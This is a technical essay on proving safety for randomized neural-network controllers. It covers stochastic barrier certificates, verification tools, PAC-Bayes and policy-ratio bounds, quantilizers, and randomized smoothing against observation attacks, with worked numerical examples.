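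Suppose a cart is two places from its charging station and three places from a staircase on the other side. The controller always heads for the station, where the run ends, but the floor is slippery and the cart moves the wrong way on 20 percent of steps. Let k be the distance from the station, so that the stairs are at k = 5, and let

V = 4^(k − 5).

One step towards the station divides V by 4 and one step away multiplies it by 4. The average after one step is 0.8 × V/4 + 0.2 × 4V, which equals V, so all three properties hold. At k = 2, V is 1/64, so the cart reaches the stairs with probability at most 1.6 percent, however long it runs. The true probability is about 1.5 percent.

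Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network to be such a function, together with the controller. They scale it differently, requiring V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, where p is the required probability of success. For p = 99 percent, V would have to grow at least a hundredfold before the system could reach an unsafe state.

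They also require V to fall by at least a fixed amount on average until the system reaches its target. The certificate then also proves that, with probability at least p, the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state. Without the target and the fixed fall, the certificate is the older stochastic barrier function. The proof covers unlimited time, whereas methods that build a finite model accumulate approximation error at every step and usually need a larger model for a longer run.

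A certificate cannot prove a bound on the probability of failure that is lower than the true probability. If a controller's noise makes failure certain in the long run, as in Crazy Climber, every valid V is therefore at least 1 at the start and the bound is useless. The designer then has to set a time limit, end the run at a target or reduce the noise.

### Adding the controller's noise to the same average

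Extending the certificate to a randomized controller changes only the average. For discrete actions, the third property becomes

sum over actions a of π(a) × (average of V(f(x, a, w)) over w) ≤ V(x),

where π(a) is the probability of action a in state x and w is the environment's disturbance. The proof that V bounds the failure probability is unchanged, because it never uses the reason why the next state is random.

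Suppose the cart's controller now picks the wrong direction on 5 percent of steps, and the floor still reverses 20 percent of all moves. The cart moves towards the station with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. Replacing the 4 in the certificate by 0.77/0.23, about 3.35, makes the average equal to V again, and the bound rises from 1.6 to 2.7 percent. The cart is less safe, but the proof takes no more work because the verifier still averages over the same two outcomes, with different weights.

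Randomness changes the verifier's problem more fundamentally on a dry floor, where the cart always moves as the controller chooses, because it introduces probabilities into a problem that had none. The deterministic controller always reaches the station. If 5 percent of the controller's choices are wrong, the strongest claim the verifier can make is that the cart reaches the stairs with probability at most 1 in 6,859, though this is smaller than either bound for the slippery floor.

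Continuous noise can require more computation. *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier for deterministic controllers in random environments. The verifier cannot compute the average of V exactly, so it divides the possible disturbances into cells, multiplies the probability of each cell by an upper bound on V there, and adds the results. It does this at every point on a grid of states and adds a safety margin for the states between grid points. Badings and colleagues say that dividing both the states and the disturbances limits how far the method scales.

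If each random quantity needs ten cells, gusts in two directions require 100 cells at every grid point, and independent noise on two motors raises this to 10,000. In a Bayesian network with 50 uncertain weights, the weights alone would require 10^50. The weight boxes of Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem because a sure guarantee covers every weight in the box, whatever its probability. Certifying them took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

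The extra cells are unnecessary when the controller's noise acts on the machine in the same way as the environment's. In the lane-keeping car, steering noise and gusts both add to the position, so the verifier can treat them as one disturbance and needs no extra dimension. If they are independent and have standard deviations of 0.0125 and 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.0515, which is 3 percent larger than that of the gusts alone. Badings and colleagues assume bounded disturbances, so a designer using their method would first have to cut off the tails of any Gaussian noise.

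Sampling could make it easier to extend the proof to the states between grid points. For this step, Badings and colleagues need a controller whose output changes gradually with the state. A controller that switches from full braking to full acceleration at some distance does not meet this condition. If it samples between the two with softmax probabilities, the average of V changes gradually with distance, provided the environment and V are smooth enough. This smoothness doesn't make the controller safer, and the designer would have to adapt the method to use it.

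In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) define certificates directly for random controllers, using one average over both the action and the environment. They show that reinforcement learning can supply the certificate. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate a value function, which is the average future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. With a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a certificate that the controller achieves its goal with probability 1.

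Suppose the off-centre car's controller steers back only when a fair coin lands heads, and the car stays in the centre once it gets there. The car earns 1 per step in the centre and nothing elsewhere, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10 percent. The value is then 10 in the centre and about 8.18 off-centre. Subtracting both from 10 gives a certificate of 0 in the centre and 1.82 off-centre. From off-centre, one coin flip lowers the certificate from 1.82 to 0.91 on average, which proves that the car returns with probability 1.

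The usual methods for finding certificates solve constrained optimisation problems that scale badly, which makes value functions an attractive alternative. But a learned value function is only an approximation, so someone still has to check that it meets the conditions everywhere. Abate and colleagues computed their value functions exactly, in a small grid world with finitely many states. Their certificates also require a set of states that the system never leaves, so unbounded Gaussian steering remains a problem if that set has to lie within the lane.

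### What current tools cover

Most existing tools do not address sampled actions over many steps. Among the methods that Marzari and colleagues list in their 2026 survey, only three cover more than one step. The others check whether the network could choose a wrong action in a given region of states, without following what happens next.

The survey's probabilistic methods give probabilistic guarantees, but the controller they verify can be entirely deterministic. Some methods, for example, search for all inputs that lead a network to an unsafe output. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map these inputs, while a sampling-based method covered 90.5 percent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent.

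Marzari and colleagues also report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so published run times are hard to compare.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) write in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* that research on neural controllers with probabilistic behaviour is scarce. Their tool handles the reverse of Bacci and Parker's problem, with a deterministic controller, actions that have random results, and a proof that covers unlimited time. The tool groups states by the conditions they meet, such as x + y ≤ 1, and adds conditions when the groups are too coarse to determine whether the controller is safe.

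Building the grouped model took only slightly longer with probabilities than without them, probably because each action has few possible results. This suggests that sampling among a few actions need not slow this stage much either, though Vinzent and colleagues did not test it.

Proving that a controller is unsafe was often much harder. Without probabilities, one unsafe run is enough. If the controller is allowed to fail in up to 10 percent of runs and each failing run has a probability of 0.01 percent, the verifier has to collect more than 1,000 failing runs. In eight of the test cases, it collected more than 10,000.

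The tool finished 16 of 32 test cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. For one controller that stacks four blocks and has two hidden layers of 16 units, the tool bounded the failure probability between 0.37 and 0.41 in 18 seconds. A controller for the same task with layers of 64 units took about two hours. In several unfinished cases, the tool narrowed the failure probability only to between 0.1 and 1. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved only one case.

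*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes controllers that sample their actions to make them easier to verify. It divides the continuous states into finitely many units before training, and the network receives only the state's unit as input, so every state in a unit has exactly the same action probabilities. The verifier can compute these by running the network once per unit. It no longer needs a bound that covers different probabilities across a group of states, which could turn one state's probability of 1 percent into a bound of 5 percent.

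Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the leading earlier method, with less effort. The polyhedra can still include states that no run reaches, and the controller loses some precision. If the lane-keeping car's units were 10 centimetres wide, it would use the same steering probabilities 1 centimetre from the centre as it would 9 centimetres away.

Newer network designs add further difficulties. Marzari and colleagues call verifying transformers an open problem, partly because many verifiers assume piecewise linear networks, and attention and softmax are not piecewise linear. Their survey does not cover diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into an action by running a network several times. If such a controller makes ten passes to produce 16 future actions for two motors, a verifier has to analyse ten copies of the network in a row, with at least 32 random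 inputs. Fixing the starting numbers would remove those inputs, but the verifier would still have to analyse all ten passes.

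## Guarantees that depend on randomness

In most of the proofs so far, the verifier had to account for the controller's randomness. PAC-Bayes bounds, policy-ratio bounds and randomized smoothing instead rely on it. Each uses results measured under one probability distribution to draw a conclusion about another. This works only where the two distributions overlap, and the action distributions of two deterministic controllers that choose different actions do not.

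### Training data that double as evidence

A controller trained on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses may have adapted to their peculiarities, so its results on those courses are probably too good. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the size of this error (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses a prior distribution over controllers before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution. Researchers call it the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. If every run costs between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training environments,

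average true cost ≤ average measured cost + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Both averages are over controllers drawn from the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over those draws of the log of the ratio of posterior to prior density. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the posterior concentrates on controllers that had little probability under the prior.

With KL = 5, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.078, so a measured cost of 0.10 gives a guaranteed upper bound of 0.178. Even with KL = 0, the square-root term would be 0.060.

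*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied this bound to robots. In one simulation, a ground vehicle had to drive for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders, using a steering rule drawn at random from a set of 50. Each run was scored 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The guarantees below hold with 99 percent confidence and use a slightly tighter version of the bound.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | Estimated true rate |
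|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data barely improved the vehicle's safety but brought the guarantee much closer to the true rate. Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone with a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6 percent. It completed 18 of 20 real flights, which is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it well.

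The bound guarantees expected cost, and with this cost it also limits the probability of a collision. It is not a sure guarantee, because it permits collisions and because, with probability up to δ, the training environments are so unrepresentative that the bound is false. It also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, though Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to limited changes in that distribution. In a test with larger obstacles than in training, the guaranteed success rate with 5,000 environments was 80.3 percent, and the estimated true rate was 91.8 percent.

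### Why a single network gets an empty bound

A continuous prior gives probability zero to any exact set of weights. If the posterior puts all its probability on one network, KL is infinite and the bound is empty. The formula for Gaussians shows how this happens. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the posterior keeps the prior's means but shrinks each standard deviation to a fraction s of its old value. Each weight then contributes ½(s² − 1 − ln s²) to KL. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

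| Remaining spread s | KL | Margin added to the measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 318 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1,808 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 4,105 | 1.43 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

No cost exceeds 1, so a margin above 1 makes the guarantee useless. Real training also moves the means, which increases the KL divergence further. The designer therefore has a reason to keep the weights random, as long as the extra randomness doesn't raise the measured cost by more than it reduces the margin.

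The problem comes from the continuous prior, so a deterministic controller chosen from a short list can avoid it. With 50 steering rules and equal prior probabilities, choosing one rule with certainty gives a KL of ln 50, or about 3.9, and a margin of 0.074. In principle, every network is on a finite list, because a computer stores each weight in finitely many bits. But with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, equal prior probabilities give a KL of about 5,500, and the bound is again vacuous.

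Statistical guarantees in general don't require a random controller, because a designer can also test a finished deterministic controller on new environments. A one-sided version of the Chernoff bound that Michelmore and colleagues used gives a margin of 0.039 for 1,000 test environments and 0.055 for 500. A designer with 1,000 environments could therefore train on half, test on the rest and get a smaller margin than the 0.078 in the PAC-Bayes example, though the controller might be worse because it had less training data. PAC-Bayes bounds use the same data for training and for the guarantee, which is most valuable when data are scarce.

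### From the average draw to one controller

The bound that Majumdar and colleagues use applies to the average over controllers drawn from the posterior. An average collision rate of 10 percent could mean that every controller crashes on one course in ten, or that one controller in ten crashes on every course. If each machine draws its weights once and keeps them, then in the second case about a tenth of the fleet would crash on every course.

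*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes the same limitation for classifiers and notes that users often need a single deterministic classifier. Disintegrated bounds address this by covering one draw instead of the average. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training data and the draw. The designer can draw one set of weights, keep it, and have a guarantee for the resulting deterministic network.

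This bound has a larger margin because it replaces KL with the Rényi divergence, which is at least as large at the orders used here, and because it depends more heavily on δ. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same variance, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is twice KL. In the example with KL = 5, the margin then grows from 0.078 to about 0.112. The designer must also fix the training algorithm in advance, whereas the usual bound holds for all posteriors at once. The guarantee covers only a single random draw from the posterior, so it does not apply if the designer uses the posterior's mean or tries several draws and keeps a favourite.

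Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, derive guarantees for a classifier that the designer chooses. They give the example of a breast cancer diagnosis, which should not change from one random draw to the next. Their main case is a weighted majority vote. Let R be the average error rate of a randomly drawn voter, a its error rate on inputs where the vote is right, and b its error rate on inputs where the vote is wrong. The error rate of the vote is then

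(R − a)/(b − a).

The vote is wrong only when at least half the weight is on wrong answers, so b is at least 0.5. In the worst case, a is zero and b is 0.5, which makes the vote's error rate 2R. If R is 10 percent, the vote errs at most 20 percent of the time. If a is also known to be 5 percent and b 70 percent, the vote errs 7.7 percent of the time, less often than the average voter. In the experiments, the guarantees were up to twice as tight as those of earlier methods for single classifiers, but the classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

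This result does not carry over to a controller that takes a vote on every action. Suppose a corridor ends in a wall, and each of three controllers, driving alone, would turn off safely at a different side aisle. At every aisle, two of the three vote to go straight, so the voting controller always hits the wall, even though twice the voters' failure rate is zero. The draw-one approach avoids this because the drawn controller stays in charge for the whole run.

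### One draw, with stability built in

Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, take that approach for control. Their training data are S recorded sequences of disturbances. The posterior gives more probability to controllers with a low measured cost, in proportion to

prior density × e^(−λ × measured cost),

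where λ sets how strongly the data count against the prior. The designer draws one set of parameters θ from the posterior and deploys that controller. If no run costs more than C, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the draw,

true cost ≤ measured cost + (1/λ) × (ln(posterior density/prior density at θ) + ln(1/δ)) + λC²/(8S).

The true cost is still an average over disturbances, so single runs can be much worse.

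Stability comes from the controller's structure instead of the statistics. The controller uses a known model of the machine to work out which disturbance has just acted. It then feeds the disturbance through a network that, whatever its parameters θ, responds to any finite total disturbance with a finite total control effort. If the machine is already stable, or a simpler controller has stabilised it, the closed loop is stable for every θ, so this part of the guarantee is not probabilistic.

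The stability result requires an accurate model and excludes disturbances that never die down, such as independent Gaussian gusts at every step. Stability also doesn't rule out collisions, since a machine can hit a wall on its way to a stable resting point.

In the main experiment, two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow valley without hitting each other or the obstacles. The controllers had about 900 parameters and trained on only 32 random starting conditions. The table shows the results for one of the two network types, averaged over five training runs. Ordinary training minimises the measured cost. One method approximates the posterior with a few controllers, called particles, and the designer picks one of them at random. Another uses a normalizing flow, which learns a distribution from which the designer can sample any number of controllers.

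| Training method | Collisions in training | Collisions in tests | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25% | 5.27% | 3,083 s |
| One particle | 0.63% | 0.90% | 3,348 s |
| Five particles | 0.78% | 0.69% | 16,680 s |
| Normalizing flow | 0.00% | 0.72% | 5,495 s |

Ordinary training had a collision rate of 5.27 percent, but the rate varied a lot between runs, with a margin of 6.16 percentage points. With the other network type, the rate was steadier, at 4.64 percent with a margin of 0.16 points, and the new methods again had collision rates below 1 percent.

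Most of the improvement came without random controllers. With one particle, there is no final selection, and the update rule reduces to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters. This training alone cut collisions from 5.27 to 0.90 percent. The experiment is good evidence that a sensible prior helps, but only slight evidence that sampling does.

The guarantees were also loose. With 32 sequences, δ = 0.1 and C = 1, the terms that depend only on λ, δ, C and S add up to 0.19, more than twice the actual test costs of 0.07 to 0.09. For up to 128 sequences, the direct method gave bounds above 1. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues got all their bounds below 1 by using part of the data to learn a better prior and the rest to compute the bound. The theorem assumes exact draws from the posterior, but the experiments drew from approximations of it. The cost combines distance from the target,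 control effort and closeness to obstacles, so bounding it does not bound the collision rate.

The designer can draw ten controllers and keep the best if each of the ten bounds uses δ/10. The margin grows with the number of candidates. In the robot task, the selected controller had 8 percent lower cost than the average draw.

### Staying close to a controller with a known failure rate

A designer who already has a fairly safe controller may want to make it faster without testing every new version on the real machine. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, bound the failure rate of the new controller before it runs. Suppose the base controller fails within T steps with probability at most ε, and in every state the new controller gives each action at most α times the probability that the base controller gives it. Then

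probability that the new controller fails ≤ α^T × ε.

The probability of a run is the product of the probability of its starting state, the controller's probability for each action, and the system's probability for each response. The simple formula assumes that only the T action probabilities change, and each grows by a factor of at most α. Every failing run therefore becomes at most α^T times as likely, and so does failure as a whole. The full theorem also allows the probabilities of the starting states and the system's responses to change, with one factor for the start and one for each step.

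With α = 1.05, T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the new controller fails in at most about 1.3 percent of runs. Although no action became more than 5 percent more likely, the bound on the failure rate is 131 times the original. At ten steps per second, these runs last ten seconds. If ε stayed at 0.0001 for longer runs, the bound would pass 100 percent at 189 steps, or about 19 seconds.

The method needs a random base controller. A deterministic one gives all but one action zero probability, and α times zero is zero, so the new controller would have to copy it exactly. Even a random base controller allows only small changes. If its steering is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 and α = 1.05, the new controller can shift the average steering by at most about 0.005. The new controller must also be slightly less noisy, because the density ratio of two Gaussians with equal widths but different means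 is unbounded in the tails. When there are only a few possible actions, the new controller can be deterministic, provided it always picks an action that the base controller takes with probability at least 1/α, here about 95 percent.

The bound is a probabilistic guarantee that depends on an estimate of ε, which Cloete and colleagues obtain by running the base controller many times. To show with 95 percent confidence that ε is at most 0.0001, the designer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the base controller's true failure probability were zero, the new controller's would be zero too, but no number of tests can show that the base controller's is zero.

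In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs gave an ε of 0.009 for the base controller. To keep the bound useful, the researchers let the controller act only a tenth as often as usual and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21. Even so, the bound reached 100 percent at an α of about 1.25. Over the same range, bounds computed from 1,000 test runs of the new controllers stayed near 2.5 percent. Part of that figure comes from the small number of tests, since the same measure gave about 2.5 percent for the base controller.

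At an α of 1.12, the failure rate was guaranteed to be at most about 10 percent, and the robot reached the goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0. Few engineers would accept a guarantee eleven times weaker for a 2 percent gain in speed. Larger changes worked well in practice. A controller trained under the ratio limit with α = 100 needed only about 12.0 steps, and its test-based bound was still about 2.5 percent. But the ratio bound gives no guarantee at that α, so the evidence for the controller's safety comes entirely from tests. The method is most useful when testing is dangerous, because it covers every intermediate controller during training.

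### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

The same reasoning underlies quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 for systems whose measure of success may leave out something important. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human operator might take. It ranks them by expected success, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its original probability.

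A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, ranked by a measure of success. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary action. The bound holds for any kind of harm that cannot be negative, including kinds the designer never thought of. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one that scores best on the measure is disastrous. An ordinary choice is disastrous one time in 1,000, while a system that maximises the measure takes the disastrous action every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the top 100 actions, so it takes the disastrous action one time in 100.

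A deterministic choice from this list is the extreme case with q = 1/1,000, where the bound on harm is 1,000 times the ordinary level. Some deterministic choices are perfectly safe, but the designer doesn't know which. Here too, randomness helps because the designer judges a choice by the worst of several possibilities.

A quantilizer limits expected harm to a fixed multiple of the expected harm from ordinary actions. This guarantee is weak if ordinary actions are already harmful, and because it limits only the average, a disastrous action remains possible. Repetition also weakens it quickly. If the system draws from the best half of actions (q = 0.5) separately at each of ten steps, the multiple can reach 2^10, or 1,024. If it instead ranks complete ten-step plans and draws one from the best half, the multiple is only 2, but there are far more plans to compare than single actions.

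### Noise that limits what an attacker can change

Randomized smoothing adds noise to a network's input to protect it against adversarial attacks. If the noise is Gaussian, the noisy versions of the original input and the attacker's altered input overlap heavily, so the network's average outputs for the two cannot differ much.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 2019 result of this kind for classifiers by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and B the size of the attack, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the input. If the network gives an answer with probability p without an attack, it still gives that answer under attack with probability at least

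Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. For a classifier, the usual final answer is the class that the network gives most often across many noisy copies. That answer is deterministic in principle, although the system has to estimate it by sampling.

A controller is harder to protect because an attacker can see how the first noisy observation affected the robot and choose the next change accordingly. The altered observations then no longer follow a simple shifted Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula still holds for a whole run if B covers all the changes made during it. In the worst case, adapting doesn't help the attacker, who makes the entire allowed change to one number in the first observation.

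Suppose a smoothed controller completes its task in 99 percent of runs without an attack.

| Total attack size B | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| σ | 90.8% |
| 2σ | 62.8% |
| 3σ | 25.0% |

The formula does not include the number of steps, but an attacker can make more changes in a longer run. A change of 0.1σ at every step adds up to σ over 100 steps and 3σ over 900, because the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. The factor α^T in the policy-ratio bound grows far faster.

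More noise can strengthen the guarantee even if it makes the controller succeed less often in normal runs. For an attack of size 0.2, a controller with noise σ = 0.1 that succeeds in 99.9 percent of normal runs has a guaranteed success rate of 86 percent. If doubling the noise lowers normal success to 99 percent, the guaranteed rate rises to 91 percent.

Earlier methods certified that an attack could not change the controller's action at any step, and they gave no useful guarantee for the run if even one action could change. Smoothing allows some actions to change and bounds the final result directly. Kumar and colleagues tested it on two simple control tasks and two video games, using 10,000 runs to compute each guarantee with 95 percent confidence. For balancing a pole on a cart and for a one-round version of Pong, the guaranteed average score under any permitted attack was higher than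 the score of an undefended controller under an actual attack.

The smoothed controllers withstood the researchers' own attacks much better than guaranteed. Either the guarantee understates their robustness on these tasks or the attacks were weak, and the experiments do not show which. Kumar and colleagues construct a case that meets the guarantee exactly, so the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. They also found that the guarantees did not scale to a full game of Pong. This is probably because the proof must cover games in which the first observation decides everything that follows.

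*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the smoothed controller but uses optimisation to find a lower bound on the average total reward directly, instead of first bounding the distribution of rewards and then computing the average, as Kumar and colleagues do.

These guarantees are probabilistic or concern expected reward, and the noise they depend on usually rules out a sure guarantee. If the lane-keeping car adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres to its measured position, the rule u = −0.5x becomes u = −0.5x + 0.1z. This is the randomized controller, which has no sure guarantee even without an attacker. Truncating the noise could restore that guarantee, but the smoothing formula would no longer apply because it assumes untruncated Gaussian noise.

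As with the drone and its pursuer, the random draws must stay secret until the controller uses them. The proof allows the attacker to know all earlier noise but not the noise about to be added, so the guarantee no longer holds if the manufacturer publishes the seed.
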